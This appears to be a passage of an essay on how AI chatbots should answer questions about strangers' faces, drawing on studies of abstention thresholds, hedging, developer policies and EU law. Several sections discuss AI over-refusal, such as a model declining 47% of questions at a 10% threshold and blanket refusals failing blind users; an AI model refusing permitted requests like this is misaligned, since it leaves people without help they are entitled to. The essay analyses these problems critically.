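Companies can easily train a chatbot to answer too often, because the people who rate its answers are its users. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants judged a series of 18 AI responses to general questions. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong answers, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were rare, and refusing some questions didn't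 make the system's other answers seem more accurate. Training a model to maximise this kind of satisfaction would therefore reward wrong answers over refusals. None of the participants were judging on behalf of a third person.

A correct answer can also harm the man. If he is gay and has told nobody, the harm to him, D, may be far larger than the benefit to the user, B. The expected value of the answer becomes p(B − D) − (1 − p)C, which is negative at every probability if D is larger than B. In that case, even certainty would not justify an answer, so neither would the 90% chance for the ten highest-scoring men in Kosinski and Wang's example.

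### Whether models can follow a threshold

A developer could tell a model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Moon tested instructions like this on small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using factual questions. How often the models declined depended much more on whether the prompt explicitly offered the option to abstain than on the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average, and adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the models decline slightly less often, by 0.8 percentage points.

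Larger models do somewhat better. In a later test by Kalai and colleagues, which Moon summarises, four frontier models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that declined every question. Models can also be too cautious. In another test, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

A separate program can instead compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon tried this too, after using graded answers to adjust the confidence figures. When the adjustment was based on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the program scored worse at the 75% threshold than offering the model "I abstain" as an option. Judgments of honesty have no graded answers to use for the adjustment. A fixed policy for each kind of question, such as describing expressions and declining to judge character, is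 therefore more practical than asking a model to estimate its chance of being right about every face.

### How readers hear hedges and percentages

People notice when a language model hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, they rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 60% of the time, compared with at least 75% for the models' internal probabilities. In further experiments, the explanations began with some version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose in that order for all three models.

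Longer explanations also raised participants' confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge followed by several sentences about a man's eyes and smile could therefore leave a user surer than the hedge alone. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability, participants' estimates became more accurate. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A user who reads "he may be dishonest" has the same problem if she knows nothing else about the man.

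Whether hedges reduce reliance on mistakes depends on which statements are hedged. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) first tested hedges on exactly the statements that were wrong. Acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. The study then placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, and 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be chance. Acceptance of the unhedged errors went from 56% to 62%, so a missing hedge may have made a mistake look safer. Nobody knows which judgments of honesty are wrong, so nobody can place hedges on exactly those judgments.

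The form of a warning also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word increased people's agreement with the AI, while showing uncertainty about the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model. So when an AI makes a claim about a stranger, it seems better to say plainly at the start that the evidence is weak than to put a "perhaps" in the middle of a sentence.

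Percentages are less vague than "may" or "probably". David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what they understood by phrases such as "very likely" in climate reports. Readers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and printing the numbers beside the words reduced the gap.

But a percentage can mislead if readers don't know what it is a percentage of. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. It means rain on about three in ten days with such a forecast, but many people thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Someone who reads "54% honest" could similarly conclude that the man tells the truth 54% of the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that exact probabilities can also sound absurd, as when a model with no information about someone's birthday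 gives a date with 1/365 confidence.

### Whether a hedge protects the person described

A reader may notice a hedge and still think worse of the person. In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence* (2018), Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues showed 32 people in Germany photographs of strangers while a recording described something each stranger had done. For example, some heard that a given man had bullied his apprentice, while others heard that he had "allegedly" done it. When participants later judged the faces, they called people negative 95% of the time after hearing bad behaviour stated as fact, 93% after hearing it hedged, and 7% after neutral descriptions.

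Participants also rated how much they liked each person on a five-point scale, which could show a milder reaction to the hedged claims that the task's two options, "negative" and "neutral", might hide. The averages were 1.82 after stated facts and 1.84 after hedged ones. A better objection than the limited options is that the hedges were weak. A separate group rated the plain statements at 6.7 out of 11 for trustworthiness and the hedged ones at 5.7, so "allegedly" created only a little doubt. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Emotions persist* adds that nobody had asked participants to take the doubt into account. Chatbot users won't be asked to do so either.

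A stronger warning helped briefly. In *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning*, Eggleston, Cook and Over (2022) paired computer-generated faces with invented tweets about good or bad deeds, and marked half the tweets as disputed. Participants rated people in the good stories 3.7 points more trustworthy on a 100-point scale than people in the bad ones when the tweets were unmarked, but the gap fell to 0.7 points, which could be chance, when they were marked. In a second experiment, participants waited ten minutes before rating the faces, and the mark no longer had a significant effect. In each experiment, the researchers replaced 42 people who hadn't noticed the mark, about a quarter of those they tested, so the benefit among ordinary readers is probably smaller.

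Doubting the source may not help either. In *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, negative headlines worsened judgments of people whether or not participants trusted the outlet. *There was not, they did not* describes experiments by the psychologist Daniel Wegner in which readers formed worse impressions of a man after a headline that asked whether he had links to the Mafia, or even one that denied it, than after a neutral headline. A chatbot that replies "I can't tell whether he is a thief" repeats the accusation. Replying "A photograph can't show that about anyone" avoids this, though nobody seems to have tested whether the difference matters to users.

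Hedges protect the speaker. *Someone told me* argues that people use phrases like its title to distance themselves from a claim and take less responsibility for it. Warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. If "he may be dishonest" lowers the company's legal risk but leaves the reader's opinion of the man nearly as low, the hedge protects the company when it should protect the man. These experiments used reports of conduct, not inferences from faces, so users might discount a chatbot's guess from a face more readily. Developers should have evidence that they do before relying on hedges to protect people.

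### Developers' rules

In September 2023, OpenAI described an early policy in the system card (a safety report) for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. The company trained the model to refuse most requests for conclusions about people that the picture or accompanying text didn't support.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a similar policy for voices. OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions that can't be answered from a recording, such as those about a speaker's intelligence, religion, sexual preference or criminal history. For traits that could plausibly be inferred from a recording, such as an accent, the model was to give a hedged answer, for example that the speaker sounds British. The share of correct responses rose from 0.60 in an early version to 0.84 in the released one. This figure covers both refusals and hedged answers, so readers can't tell whether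 the remaining 16% were mostly guesses about intelligence or needless refusals to discuss accents.

The same division suits photographs, but the traits divide differently. OpenAI counted eye colour as ungrounded when judged from a voice, but a clear portrait shows it. The division also depends only on whether the evidence supports the inference, so it would not protect a man whose picture really did reveal his sexual orientation.

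Developers' usage policies mostly restrict what customers do with a model. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. It also forbids inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids scoring people for trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent, and Google's December 2024 policy forbids using biometric data without legally required consent. These rules clearly cover an employer who screens applicants' faces, but they give much less guidance on how confident a chatbot may sound when a passenger asks about a stranger on a train.

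The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, ranked a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking fits the threshold rule when only the user's interests matter. But for a man who has told nobody he is gay, a confident right answer about his sexuality could be the worst of the five. The document had separate rules on privacy, and a question like this has to be checked against those before the ranking applies.

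### Limits under EU law

The EU's AI Act has banned some appearance judgments since February 2025. Companies may not sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. They also may not sell or use systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act also bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime.

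The Act distinguishes emotions, such as happiness, from visible expressions, such as a smile. Detecting an obvious smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. The definition also excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness.

Software built to identify gay people from photographs would clearly break the rules. A general chatbot that answers one user's question is harder to classify, because the Act defines biometric categorisation partly by a system's purpose. Honesty and intelligence are not among the forbidden categories, so a developer could obey these bans and still let its chatbot say that the man in the jumper is dishonest.

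### The case against refusing everything

Some people have good reasons to ask about a person's appearance, and refusing all such questions, though the simplest policy, would fail them. Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, began testing picture descriptions by GPT-4 in 2023. By September, according to the GPT-4V system card, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. They wanted to know what people looked like in person, in social media posts and in their own photographs. When the app began hiding faces that summer, Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, told the *New York Times* that he wanted the same access to this information as a sighted person has.

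The threshold formula assumes that silence costs nothing. If a refusal costs the user R, then answering is better than refusing when

p > (C − R)/(C + B)

Suppose a blind woman asks whether the man across the table is smiling. If B = 1 and C = 2, the usual threshold is 67%. If a refusal also does her one unit of harm, because she can't follow the conversation as well, the threshold falls to 33%. She still needs to hear when the picture is unclear, since she can't check the answer by looking.

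Blind users may also want to know how people come across. A sighted guest at a party can see that a stranger looks friendly, and a blind guest could reasonably want that impression too. If the model left it out, she would lack information the sighted guests have. The model can tell her that he looks friendly rather than that he is friendly, which is a less reliable claim and not what she asked for.

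Refusing to comment on someone's appearance can be dangerous when they show signs of illness. Sudden drooping on one side of the face can be a sign of a stroke, and early treatment matters a great deal. If a justified warning does twenty times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the model should give a warning when the probability of a stroke is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. It should describe the drooping and urge the user to call an ambulance, without declaring that the person has had a stroke. The low threshold applies to the advice because an unnecessary call does relatively little harm.

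People also ask about photographs of themselves. A man choosing a profile picture may want to know whether he looks stern in it. If the answer is wrong, he is the person most affected, and he can compare it with what his friends think. But the model can't verify that the picture is of him. Someone could upload a colleague's photograph and call it their own, so the model shouldn't guess sexual orientation on the basis of that claim, especially since a person who really is asking about himself doesn't need a chatbot to tell him his orientation.

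### What the public thinks AI should infer

The 3,745 participants in *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* gave written reasons for their views on software that judges portraits for advertising or hiring. Their reasons mostly concerned whether a face provides enough evidence and whether the inference would be useful or harmful. For intelligence, trustworthiness, likability and assertiveness, comments rejecting the inference outnumbered comments accepting it by about five to one. Nearly three-quarters of the comments rejecting it cited a lack of evidence. One participant thought that even a sophisticated system would do "no better than a random guess" at judging assertiveness.

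In 55% of their comments, people who accepted such inferences in hiring argued that the trait was relevant to the job, for instance because employees have to get on with their colleagues. That explains why an employer would want to know whether an applicant is likable, but it isn't evidence that likability can be judged from a portrait.

People objected less to software inferring visible characteristics in hiring. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), the average rating was 4.19 for skin colour, close to neutral, compared with 5.16 for likability. About half of the comments against these inferences called the characteristics irrelevant, and only 15% doubted that software could detect them.

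These views support a policy that considers both evidence and consequences, as the threshold rule does. They are weaker support for any particular answer from a chatbot, because the participants were online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the study concerned companies rather than private users and included no questions about illness or sexual orientation.

### Six answers about one photograph

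Suppose a sighted stranger uploads the picture of the man in the jumper and asks "Is he smiling?" without giving a reason. The model can answer "Yes, slightly." A hedge would only add clutter, because the smile is visible, the user can check it, and a mistake would do almost no harm. The model shouldn't add that he is happy.

A model asked "How old is he?" should give a range, such as "Probably in his twenties, but I could easily be five years out." The range should come from the model's measured errors on people of known age. If the user has to decide whether he is over 18, the model should recommend checking a document, because an error of a year or two could change the decision.

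For "Does he look honest?", a reasonable answer is "Many people would probably find him trustworthy, partly because he is smiling, but that tells you very little about whether he is honest." This describes the impression he makes and discourages the user from treating it as evidence of his character. The model should answer in the same way when the impression is less favourable, and point to things such as a stern expression or harsh lighting. If it reported only good impressions, users would soon learn that silence meant a bad one. If the user says she is deciding whether to lend him money, the model should leave the impression out, since she may act on it despite the warning.

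The model should refuse to answer "Is he honest?" and explain why: "A photograph can't show that about anyone. If you're deciding whether to trust him with something, references or his past conduct would be a better guide." Giving a percentage would be worse than refusing, because there is nothing to test it against and the evidence on narrower kinds of trustworthiness falls far below any sensible threshold.

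It should also refuse to answer "Is he gay?", by saying something like "I don't guess people's sexual orientation from photographs." A true answer could do him serious harm, even though there is a criterion for checking it and a tested classifier might support a probability. The refusal has to be the same for everybody, because if a model answered "probably straight" about most men, which would usually be right, and refused to answer about the rest, its refusals would out people.

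If a user asks whether a man in a photograph is ill, the model should describe what it sees and acknowledge the limits of a photograph, for example by saying, "I can't see any obvious sign of illness, but many illnesses don't show in a photograph." If one side of his face were drooping, the model should point that out and tell the user to get help immediately. It shouldn't guess at a long-term or private condition from his weight or skin just because a stranger is curious. If the user is sitting opposite him on a train and is worried, the model can suggest asking him whether he is all right.
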